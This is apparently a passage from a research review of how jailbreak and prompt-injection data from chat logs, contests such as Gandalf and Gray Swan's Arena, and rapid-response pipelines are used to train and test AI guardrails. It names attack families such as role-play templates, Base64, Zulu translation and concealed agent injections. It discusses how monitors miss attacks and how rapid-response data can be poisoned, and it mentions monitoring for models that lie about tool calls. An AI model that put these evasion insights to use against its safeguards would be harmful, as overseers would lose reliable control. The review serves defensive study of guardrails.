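The researchers used this data to train a model to refuse, not to train a separate guardrail. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 300,000 general examples, with and without 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak. Adding the WildJailbreak examples cut the success rate of held-out attacks made by the same method from 71.0% to 1.7%, and that of a separate collection of jailbreaks that circulate online from 66.0% to 14.0%. The second result better indicates how the model would handle new attacks, although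 some of those jailbreaks probably also appear in the logs.

The model needed the harmless lookalikes to avoid refusing harmless requests. When the researchers trained it only on the harmful examples, it refused 54.4% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% when they used the full mixture. Sharma and colleagues found something similar when they generated harmless chemistry questions for Anthropic's classifiers.

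This method takes tactics from the public but harms from GPT-4 and a list of categories, so it loses one advantage of chat logs. Because nobody told the users what to ask for, one of them might have found a harm that no developer had listed. But the pipeline discards a conversation unless OpenAI's classifier flags it and Llama Guard agrees, and the ToxicChat test suggests that OpenAI's classifier alone misses a lot. WildTeaming reduces this problem by accepting a conversation if the classifier flags either the request or the answer, but a harm outside both classifiers' categories would probably still be dropped.

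### Gandalf

In a contest, people attack because the organisers ask them to. Gandalf, an online game by the security company Lakera, gives a chatbot a secret password and challenges players to extract it. Each level adds a different defence. Since the game opened in May 2023, more than a million players have submitted over 40 million prompts and guesses.

The game labels attacks automatically, because a player who enters the right password must have got it out of the chatbot. The label records whether an attack worked, whereas most datasets record only whether it looked malicious. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) used these labels in a randomised experiment in late 2024. They assigned 15,448 players to different models and types of chatbot, varied the order of the defences, and published 279,675 prompts.

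The three main defences were a search for forbidden words, a second model that checked the exchange, and detailed instructions to the chatbot. When Pfister and colleagues resubmitted the last prompt of each session, only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by every defence, and each defence caught some that the others missed. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached a level combining all three defences beat it, depending on the type of chatbot.

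Pfister and colleagues also tried ending a session after a set number of flagged messages. With the combined defence and a limit of three, this stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every individual defence. It works because attackers usually fail several times before they succeed. If each message has an independent chance $p$ of being flagged, the chance that a session of $n$ messages reaches a limit of $T$ is

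$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Suppose a guardrail flags half of an attacker's messages and ends a session after three flags. It would stop the attacker within ten messages about 95% of the time. An innocent user whose messages are wrongly flagged 1% of the time would lose a 50-message session only 1.4% of the time, compared with 39% if a single flag were enough. The risk is much higher for someone whose ordinary work triggers the guardrail 10% of the time, who would lose a 50-message session 89% of the time.

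The experiment gives only a rough idea of that drawback. Its borderline harmless sessions were drawn at random from 60 prompts that Pfister and colleagues wrote to trigger the defences. In a real product, attackers can also open new sessions or accounts.

Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that password extraction is a narrow task. The password is harmless, so a classifier trained on these prompts learns to recognize attempts to coax information out of a model, but learns little about weapons, fraud or an agent's misuse of its tools.

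### Gray Swan's Arena

The security company Gray Swan runs contests on a wider range of harms. Its first, in autumn 2024, drew 631 people, and Gray Swan paid them $40,000 for jailbreaks of 25 models. In March and April 2025 it ran a larger contest on AI agents, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, competing for $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every scenario.

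The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a forbidden result. In one, attackers had to make an assistant for medical clerks reveal another patient's records. Prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks for a benchmark. They planned to keep its leaderboard private so that developers couldn't tune their models to the test.

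A follow-up contest counted only prompt injections that the agent also concealed from its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with its largest contest so far, again on prompt injection. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes. The organisers planned to release new scenarios every week until 2 November.

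Attacks from these contests reach training data by several routes. After the follow-up contest, each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the UK and US government institutes received all the attacks. The public got 95 attacks on the open model Qwen that had not worked on any closed model. These are probably the least useful for training, because in a wider test none of the attacks that had broken Qwen worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while those that had broken Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models.

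According to its *Stay Ahead of AI Threats*, Gray Swan also adds techniques found in the Arena to its own products, the guardrail Cygnal and the automated attacker Shade. Reflection AI co-sponsored the October contest, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It used Shade to test its cyber monitor, which it had trained partly on data from Gray Swan, so one entrant's idea could end up in both the training and the test.

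The two contest papers measure how vulnerable the models are and show that the Arena produces thousands of working attacks. They don't compare guardrails trained with and without those attacks, so they don't show how much the attacks improve a guardrail.

### What contests reward

Entrants have little reason to look for a harm the organisers didn't list. In the follow-up contest, they knew the exact action they had to trigger, including the details of the tool call, and could see the earlier conversation. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the contest's success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also chose only actions that the user would clearly not want. That makes judging easier but excludes cases like the confidential customer file in the opening section, where the action looks like normal work.

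Prize rules also affect how varied the attacks are. The 2025 agent contest paid partly for speed and for the number of successful attacks, so an entrant with a working template could profit from reusing it. In the follow-up, the most widely reused template appeared in 63 successful attacks, all by one person, across 21 scenarios and nine models. Microsoft tried to encourage harder finds in its own contest, LLMail-Inject. Its *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) explains that teams earned extra points for being early and for solving levels that few others solved.

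The contests depend heavily on a few people, so who enters matters. The best performer in the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking chatbots. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. Partly for this reason, the new Arena has exercises for beginners. Criminals also have good reason not to submit attacks they can profit from.

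### Do outsiders find what insiders miss?

In *Test Safety at Scale*, Gray Swan promises to find "the vulnerabilities your internal team can't", but gives no comparison to support this. The closest thing to one is in *WildTeaming at Scale*, which counts the distinct tactics in several collections of prompts. The table's last column, calculated from the paper's figures, crudely adjusts for the size of each collection.

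| Source | Prompts | Distinct tactics | Per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat users | 8,981 | 3,903 | 43 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M users | 7,873 | 2,526 | 32 |
| Jailbreaks shared online | 666 | 510 | 77 |
| PAIR (automated attacker) | 400 | 162 | 41 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's public safety data) | 500 | 66 | 13 |

The logs contain by far the most tactics, but also by far the most prompts. Dividing the number of tactics by the number of prompts overcorrects, because tactics repeat more often in a larger sample. A fair test would have drawn the same number of prompts from each source. The prompts from the logs had also passed filters that kept only attacks that worked. The safest conclusion is that people who were really trying to get around a chatbot's rules used more varied tactics than those found in HH-RLHF. Prompts in HH-RLHF contained fewer than two tactics each, compared with about six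 in the logs.

*WildTeaming at Scale* doesn't report how many tactics appear in both the developers' attacks and the logs, so its counts can't show what either group missed. But it names some tactics that earlier research had not systematically documented, such as disguising a harmful request as a joke. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts in the follow-up Arena contest into 27 strategies, and two of the three most effective were forms of social engineering that researchers had already discussed for years.

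None of these studies gave outsiders and a developer's own team the same target and the same amount of time. Anthropic's comparison of Anvil with human red-teamers came closer, but it compared people with a machine. The evidence supports using outsiders to find more ways to cause a known harm. There is much less evidence on whether they find new harms, because contests fix the harms in advance and the main attempt to mine the chat logs filtered out anything that existing classifiers didn't recognise.

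### How guardrails trained on this data do elsewhere

Most of these datasets date from before 2025, but developers still train on them. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how well classifiers trained on such data handle data from other sources. Fomin combined 18 public datasets, including WildJailbreak and prompts from Gandalf and a similar password game called Mosscap, then left each dataset out of training in turn and used it as the test.

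A probe on Llama 3.1 was 99.5% accurate on the password games when its training data included other prompts from the same source, and 79.4% accurate when it didn't. On WildJailbreak, its accuracy was 78.6% when that dataset was left out of training. About 91% of the prompts in that test were attacks, so a guardrail that blocked everything would have been more accurate. Across all the datasets, the probe's AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912.

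This may be partly because each dataset has a recognisable style. A simple classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. If every prompt from a password game is an attack and every email from another dataset is harmless, a guardrail can score well by recognising the source. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best improved accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

Other recent results look much better, but the tests are closer to the training data. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that a guardrail caught 96.7% of the attacks in WildJailbreak and wrongly blocked 9.05% of the harmless prompts. Its training data, WildGuardMix, includes attacks made with WildTeaming, the method that produced WildJailbreak. The guardrail also wrongly blocked 4% of prompts in XSTest, a separate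 set of harmless prompts containing alarming words.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed some risk topics from WildGuardMix before training its guardrail, then tested the guardrail on those topics. The guardrail still recognised most of these harms, probably partly because the training prompts came from the same dataset and had a similar style. Accuracy dropped notably only for copyright violations, to 62.2%. A request to reproduce a song or a book chapter doesn't sound dangerous, so training on examples of violence and fraud does little to help a guardrail recognise it.

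## Rapid response: multiplying one observed attack into a training set

Chat logs and contests supply thousands of real attacks, but these are often months old and come from someone else's service. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for developers to learn from a single attack on their own system soon after it succeeds.

Because attackers have broken some of the best fixed defences for language models within hours of release, Peng and colleagues accept that some attacks will get through. In their approach, the developer looks for successful attacks and tries to block the whole class of attack before many people can use it. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic similarly said it suspected that no model can currently resist every jailbreak.

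### From one attack to a thousand

The method needs at least one confirmed jailbreak of each kind. A language model (Llama 3.1 70B in the main experiment) reads the jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes a new prompt that uses the same strategy to ask for something else. For example, if the observed attack disguised a request about identity theft as a film script, a variant might disguise a request about hacking as one. Peng and colleagues had the model make 1,000 attempts per strategy, spread across many harmful requests. Unlike the automated attackers, which run an open-ended search for attacks, this method copies a strategy that has already worked.

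Every variant gets the label "harmful", sometimes wrongly. One failed variant was a question about how to make an emergency warning device from household items. Peng and colleagues report that many variants failed to reproduce the original attack faithfully, and they describe no step for removing them, so the guardrail probably learned from some harmless prompts labeled as harmful.

### Five ways to use the variants

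Peng and colleagues compared five methods. The first four in the table screen the user's request, while the fifth, the defensive prompt, changes what the guarded model reads.

| Method | How it uses the attacks and variants | How well it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the attacks, and revises any that also match harmless prompts | Very good on the same strategies, much worse on altered versions |
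| Fine-tuning | The guardrail trains on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts | Best on both, with the smallest rise in refusals |
| Embeddings with logistic regression | A simple classifier learns to separate attacks from harmless prompts, using a list of numbers that represents each prompt | Also much worse on altered versions |
| Retrieved examples | The guardrail sees the five known attacks most similar to the new request | Held up better on altered versions than patterns or embeddings |
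| Defensive prompt | A language model writes a reminder of the rules, which the system adds to the user's request | Sometimes better on altered versions than on the originals |

The benchmark for this comparison, RapidResponseBench, uses six published attack strategies. They include coded requests, conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually, and long prompts filled with examples of a model misbehaving. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each guarded by Llama Guard 2.

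Peng and colleagues also made an altered version of each strategy and kept it out of training. For instance, they used a different code in the coded attack and more examples in the long prompt. Training and test attacks made different harmful requests, so the guardrail couldn't succeed by memorising them.

With one observed example of each attack strategy, fine-tuning cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the same strategies and more than 15 on altered versions of them. Of every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would previously have succeeded, about 4 using the original strategies and 64 using the altered versions still got through.

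All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests from WildChat. Fine-tuning added very few refusals, partly because Peng and colleagues reset the threshold after training to keep the refusal rate where it had been. But the harmless training prompts also came from WildChat, which Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on before. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have added so few refusals partly because it adapted the guardrail to WildChat. A service whose users write differently could see more false alarms.

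### Why the number of variants mattered

When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the guardrail without variants, attacks succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the original and altered versions. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the figure fell to about 1.3%. In the run without variants, they repeated the observed attacks until the training set was as large, so the improvement came from variety rather than longer training.

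A stronger writing model helped much less. Replacing the weakest model (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) reduced successful attacks by about 40%, and the improvement was uneven between those sizes. The other four methods hardly benefited from a stronger model.

The experiment doesn't establish why, but the likely explanation is that a single attack doesn't show whether the strategy or the subject makes it harmful. Across a thousand variants, the subject changes while the strategy stays the same, so the guardrail learns to recognise the strategy. OpenAI's sentence templates about demographic groups and objects relied on a similar contrast. Even a weak model can replace one request with another, so better writing adds little. A stronger model may also refuse more often to write attacks, one of the complications Peng and colleagues mention.

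### How realistic was the test?

Peng and colleagues simulated the deployment by running existing attack tools, giving each update method some attacks confirmed to have succeeded, and writing the altered versions themselves. These stayed the same whatever the guardrail learned, whereas a real attacker whose prompt stops working will try another.

One attack may also have been unusually easy to learn. Llama Guard 2 blocked its long prompts full of examples until Peng and colleagues added the same sentence to every message in the prompts to tell the guardrail that the message was safe. The updated guardrail could have caught many of these attacks just by recognising that sentence.

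Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the system updates itself may design attacks with that process in mind. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, later showed that planted examples making up 1% of the training data can corrupt a classifier updated by rapid response.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test of the method on about 16,000 human-written prompts from the red-teaming of its first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated variants from the earlier half and trained a classifier on them. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

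This is better evidence than the benchmark, because the later prompts came from people who were trying hard to get past the classifier. But they were attacking the old classifier, so they had no reason to abandon approaches that the new one had learned to block. Anthropic also had thousands of prompts to generate variants from, so the result doesn't show how well the method would have worked with a single example.

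The update also raised the false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks it could probably reverse the increase by generating more harmless examples of advanced biology.

### Noticing the first success

RapidResponseBench assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the user has received it. This is partly reasonable, because checks that are too slow or expensive to run during a conversation can run afterwards. But the benchmark treats a language model's judgement of each answer as correct. A real monitor misses some successful attacks, and because feedback is censored, those look like ordinary traffic.

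A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds $k$ times a day, a monitor notices each success with probability $d$, and the developer needs $r$ days to release an update. The expected number of successes before the update is then about

$$\frac{1}{d} + kr.$$

The hypothetical service in the opening section missed 20 harmful requests a day. If they all used one new jailbreak, the monitor detected 5% of successful attacks and an update took two days, about 20 attacks would succeed by the time the monitor detected one, and 40 more would succeed before the update. If the monitor detected only 0.5%, about 200 would succeed before the first detection, and again 40 more before the update. Updating the guardrail instantly would prevent only the last 40 in either case. If the monitor couldn't detect this kind of attack at all, the response would never start.

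Peng and colleagues suggest bug bounties as well as monitoring. They expect monitoring to work best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use methods similar to those of malicious users. Developers also need to be able to test and release an update quickly once they know about an attack.

How well rapid response works also depends on the type of misuse. If a single answer can cause serious harm, blocking the next one is too late. This is a particular problem for agents, which can do damage with a single action, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. The method is better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges. It also helps if people first try a jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, because the developer may notice before anyone uses it for something dangerous.

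Anthropic's case for using rapid response against biological and chemical weapons relies on this condition. It expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for only a few days would be of limited use. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might instead get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model, but it left such cases out of its main analysis because it considers them less likely.

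### How quickly developers respond

Anthropic and OpenAI both use some form of rapid response, and Anthropic has published more detail. To find the first successful attacks, Anthropic uses monitoring classifiers, which can be more powerful than the live ones because they don't have to run in real time. It also pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires contractors to watch public forums and black markets.

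Once Anthropic has an example, it needs 30 to 40 minutes to train a new classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it. Releasing the classifier can take days longer. Anthropic says that it can often fix a problem within 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers, but that fixing a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months. Training on more variants would not have been enough to handle the encoded conversations that led Anthropic to restructure its guardrail in 2025.

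Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If each took five days to fix, that expectation would hold only if new ones appeared no more than once every 25 to 50 days. Experts can find jailbreaks much faster than that. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, notes that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. But the institute's testers are specialists who work with developers, so their speed is only a rough guide to how often working jailbreaks become public.

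OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT Agent that let US government testers take control of the computer systems the agent could access in that session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day of the testers' report. But the attack combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with a hijacking of the agent, so the quick fix is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI can retrain a guardrail.

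OpenAI's work with the UK institute on biological misuse is closer to what Peng and colleagues propose. The two teams met roughly once a week from May to August 2025. The institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led to focused training of OpenAI's classifiers, while others required changes to the product or to how OpenAI enforced its policies. The testers reported their successful attacks, so OpenAI didn't have to find them in its traffic.

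In October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, OpenAI called its work on the Atlas browser a "rapid response loop". The loop relies mainly on the company's automated attacker, so it can begin before any real attack succeeds. OpenAI gave no response times for either system.

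The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 followed a disagreement between Anthropic and the US government over how urgently to fix a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had used it to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to CNAS, the government restricted access after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

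Anthropic then trained a classifier to block the behaviour in the report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a block rate of over 99% for that technique but no result for altered versions, which were the harder test in RapidResponseBench. It also doesn't say whether Anthropic generated variants for training. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

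The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Reviewing the evidence and negotiating may have taken much of that time, so it isn't a measure of how long the classifier took to build. Anthropic has since said it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and that it is creating a team to monitor important reporting channels around the clock. Under its draft severity scale, Anthropic can also raise a jailbreak's rating if no fix is likely soon.

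## AdaptiveGuard: treating unfamiliar inputs as possible attacks

Rapid response can't begin until someone recognises a successful attack. AdaptiveGuard is designed to work without that step. It treats any input that looks unlike its training data as a possible attack and updates itself at once.

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) grew out of work with Transurban, which runs toll roads. Transurban's Australian customers used to get help from a virtual assistant with fixed menus, which was safe because it could only give replies that staff had written. Its replacement uses a language model and accepts any text, so someone could try to make it explain how to avoid paying a toll. After talking with nine of the engineers, Yang and colleagues looked for a guardrail that could keep learning about new attacks after launch.

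The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard caught 72% of 100 unsafe prompts from Aegis, a public safety dataset. It caught fewer when the researchers disguised the same requests: 50% inside a role-play template, 20% inside computer code, and 12% in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. These figures don't show how many of the missed requests a model protected by Llama Guard would have understood and answered.

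### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

AdaptiveGuard is a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. Yang and colleagues trained it to classify 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts from Aegis. They also gave it 17,176 examples of unfamiliar inputs from *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of jailbreaks for testing models that accept images as well as text. AdaptiveGuard learned only to separate these jailbreaks from the Aegis prompts, not to classify them as unsafe.

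It did so through an auxiliary loss, which uses a quantity called energy. If the classifier gives an input the raw scores $z_i$ for "safe" and "unsafe", the energy is

$$s(x) = -T\log\sum_i e^{z_i/T},$$

where $T$ is a constant. With $T=1$, scores of 5 and 0 give an energy of about −5.0, while scores of 0 and 0 give −0.7. Energy is therefore low when at least one class gets a high score. The auxiliary loss is

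$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OOD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\left[\max(0,\,s(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}\left[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-s(x'))^2\right].$$

Training includes a loss that pushes the energy of Aegis prompts below $m_{\text{in}}$ and that of the jailbreaks above $m_{\text{out}}$. Yang and colleagues gave this loss the same weight as the ordinary classification loss.

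Once in use, AdaptiveGuard judges unfamiliarity by a different measure, the Mahalanobis distance. It averages the model's activations in the second-to-last layer to get a list of features, $f(x)$. From the training prompts, the developers have already computed the average features of each class, $\mu_{\text{safe}}$ and $\mu_{\text{unsafe}}$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. The distance to class $c$ is

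$$d_c(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

AdaptiveGuard takes the smaller of the two distances and flags the input if that distance exceeds a threshold. In the best configuration, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the distances in the training set.

Suppose there were only two features, one for how threatening the vocabulary is and one for how far the text departs from ordinary spelling. Let the safe mean be (0, 0) and the unsafe mean (6, 0). The first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 0.5, and they vary independently. The distance is then

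$$d_c(x)=\sqrt{\left(\frac{x_1-\mu_{c,1}}{2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{x_2-\mu_{c,2}}{0.5}\right)^2}.$$

If the features are normally distributed, about 99% of each class lies within a distance of 3 from its mean, so 3 can serve as the threshold.

| Input | Features | Distance to safe mean | Distance to unsafe mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly threatening request | (9, 0) | 4.5 | 1.5 | Familiar |
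| Encoded harmful request | (0, 3) | 6.0 | 6.7 | Flagged |
| Harmful request in ordinary office language | (1, 0.25) | 0.7 | 2.5 | Familiar |

The first two inputs are each three units from the nearest mean in a straight line. But in the training data, vocabulary varies a lot while spelling barely varies, so three units of unusual spelling count four times as much as three units of unusual vocabulary. The encoded request contains no threatening words, so a classifier that relied on vocabulary would pass it, but the weighted distance still reveals it. The third request is as harmful as the others, but it lies close to the safe mean.

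### Learning from flagged inputs

Each flagged input triggers an update. A network that trains on a few strange examples can lose much of what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. AdaptiveGuard limits this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

A GPT-2 matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns contains 589,824 numbers. Yang and colleagues used a rank of 32, so $B$ has 32 columns and $A$ has 32 rows. Together they contain 49,152 numbers, a twelfth as many as the full matrix. Updates change only these numbers. One update takes 0.6 seconds and 1.3 GB of memory, compared with 2 seconds and 27 GB for the larger Llama Guard.

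An update also needs a label. In the experiments, every input used for an update was an attack, so the correct label was always "unsafe". Yang and colleagues do not describe a way to check, in live use, whether a flagged input is harmful before the guardrail learns from it.

### How well it flagged ten known attacks

The main test applied published attack methods to a benchmark and did not use attacks observed in Transurban's traffic. Yang and colleagues disguised 1,050 unsafe Aegis prompts with ten jailbreak methods, including role-play, ciphers, code and translation into Zulu. They mixed these with 954 undisguised prompts, 314 safe and 640 unsafe.

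AdaptiveGuard separated the disguised prompts from the ordinary ones with an F1 score of 96.1%, better than three other detection methods. The reported recall is 95.5%, although the count of 992 flagged attacks gives 94.5%. Yang and colleagues tried three thresholds and reported the one that did best on the test data, which slightly inflates the result.

The reported precision of 96.8% implies that AdaptiveGuard flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. If it flagged harmless requests at the same rate on the hypothetical service in the opening section, it would flag about 35,000 of them a day, along with at most 200 harmful ones. If it then learned from all the flagged requests as if they were attacks, over 99% of its new labels would be wrong.

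The test may have been easier because AdaptiveGuard could flag some jailbreaks simply for being long. Yang and colleagues trained it only on prompts of under 100 characters, because Transurban's customers usually write short messages, but many role-play jailbreaks are several paragraphs long. Testing it on long harmless messages would have shown how much this mattered.

### How quickly it learned, and what it forgot

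For each attack type, Yang and colleagues held out 50 of the flagged prompts for testing and updated the guardrail on the rest, about 50, one prompt at a time. AdaptiveGuard reached its best performance after a median of two updates, while Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed four. AdaptiveGuard needed 38 updates for the slowest attack type. The Base64 and Zulu attacks were among the hardest for both guardrails.

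Two updates are probably enough for some attacks because prompts made from the same template share most of their text. Unlike Peng and colleagues, Yang and colleagues did not test altered versions of each attack, so their result doesn't show whether AdaptiveGuard learned to recognize an attack's strategy or just its template.

The researchers also updated a single guardrail on all ten attack types in turn. It blocked every held-out attack, and they conclude that it retains what it learned from earlier attacks. But by their description, they tested each attack type just after the guardrail had learned it, so the results don't show whether it still blocked the first type after learning the tenth.

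To measure forgetting, Yang and colleagues tested the updated guardrails on the 954 ordinary prompts. AdaptiveGuard's median F1 score was 85%, and updating changed its score by at most 0.4 percentage points. The larger Llama Guard scored 80%, but AdaptiveGuard had the advantage of training on the same dataset.

Both scores look less impressive beside a guardrail that blocks everything. Since 640 of the 954 prompts were unsafe, such a guardrail would have a precision of 67% and a recall of 100%, and its F1 score on unsafe prompts would be

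$$\frac{2\times 0.671\times 1}{0.671+1}=0.803.$$

When Yang and colleagues updated all of AdaptiveGuard's weights instead of using LoRA, it blocked every held-out attack, and its F1 score on ordinary prompts was between 80.0% and 80.1% whichever attack it was trained on. It may have started to block almost everything, which would produce about these numbers, but we can't be sure because Yang and colleagues don't explain how their F1 score combines the two classes. The steady 85% with LoRA is better evidence that the LoRA updates did little damage on ordinary prompts.

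But the experiment can't show whether AdaptiveGuard learned to treat anything odd as unsafe. Every update used a correctly flagged attack, and every prompt in the forgetting test was of a familiar kind. A guardrail that blocked all unusual inputs could have scored just as well. A fair test would have included harmless examples of Zulu requests, code and role-play in both the updates and the final test.

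### Had it seen the attacks before?

AdaptiveGuard learned to recognize unfamiliar inputs partly from JailBreakV, so any overlap between that collection and the ten test attacks would make those attacks less unfamiliar. Luo and colleagues built JailBreakV's text attacks from 78 jailbreak templates, automatically generated strings of characters, persuasive rewordings and two kinds of indirect phrasing. The templates come from *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023), which collected them from the website Jailbreak Chat.

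At least two of the ten test attacks appear in this material. Yang and colleagues cite the same website as their source for the role-play jailbreak AIM, and an entry in the published *JailBreakV 28K* dataset uses the AIM template. Liu and colleagues also list four versions of DAN, another role-play jailbreak in the test. Luo and colleagues name no method that uses ciphers, Base64 or Zulu, and they deliberately left out attacks that rely on other languages.

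The overlap can't explain most of the result. AdaptiveGuard missed 58 of the 1,050 attacks. Even if all 58 belonged to the eight types other than AIM and DAN, it would still have flagged 93% of the attacks in those eight. Some of the eight may share other features with the templates, since about 97% of the templates ask the model to pretend something. The simpler explanation for why it flagged encoded text is that such text looks nothing like short English questions.

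A classifier trained on examples of unfamiliar inputs may still fail to recognise very different ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained an image classifier to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The classifier put bottles and cans in that group, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there. A developer who uses known jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar inputs could have the same problem with a jailbreak that resembles none of them.

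### Unusual and harmful are different properties

Distance can reveal a known harm in disguise because the disguise changes the form of the text. But a new harm in plain words, such as the opening section's request to forward a confidential customer file, lies among the safe examples, like the third input in the table above. No threshold would separate it from them, so AdaptiveGuard would neither flag it nor learn from it.

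More training on the same two classes doesn't necessarily help a classifier detect unfamiliar inputs, because it only pushes the classifier to learn features that separate those classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUC was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance, because the network had learned little that distinguished dogs from cats. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise notes that Mahalanobis distance works best on inputs that differ greatly from the training data in meaning and style, and often misses inputs that are similar to it.

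*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea behind AdaptiveGuard further, with a guardrail that learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. The reasoning is that attacks must depart from typical language to work. When set to catch 95% of the posts in one offensive-language dataset, the guardrail wrongly flagged 2% of safe prompts. When set to catch 95% of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, which mostly state their aim plainly, it wrongly flagged at least 59%.

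An older method that fits bell-shaped clusters to the safe prompts had an AUC of 0.225 on MaliciousInstruct, meaning it rated a random safe prompt as stranger than a random harmful one more than three-quarters of the time. Even the good results may partly reflect differences in writing style, because Ganguly and colleagues took the offensive posts and the safe prompts from different datasets. Fomin found that a simple classifier can usually tell which dataset a prompt comes from.

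### Does detecting the unfamiliar help a guardrail?

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) offers a more careful test. Commercial guardrails may already have been trained on any failure a researcher can think of, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure excluded from it, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls. They set every threshold so that the guardrail flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

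They also measured how often each guardrail flagged harmless conversations translated into Swahili, a language that did not appear in the training data. The table shows the results for guardrails built on a model with 9 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text.

| Guardrail | Average recall on the seven failures | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
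| Classifier alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With a language model's estimate of its own uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Using Mahalanobis distance raised recall by six points, but it also made the guardrail flag almost every harmless conversation in Swahili. If the guardrail had then trained on its own flags, as AdaptiveGuard does, it would have learned to block Swahili speakers. Using perplexity gave most of the same improvement in recall with far fewer false alarms.

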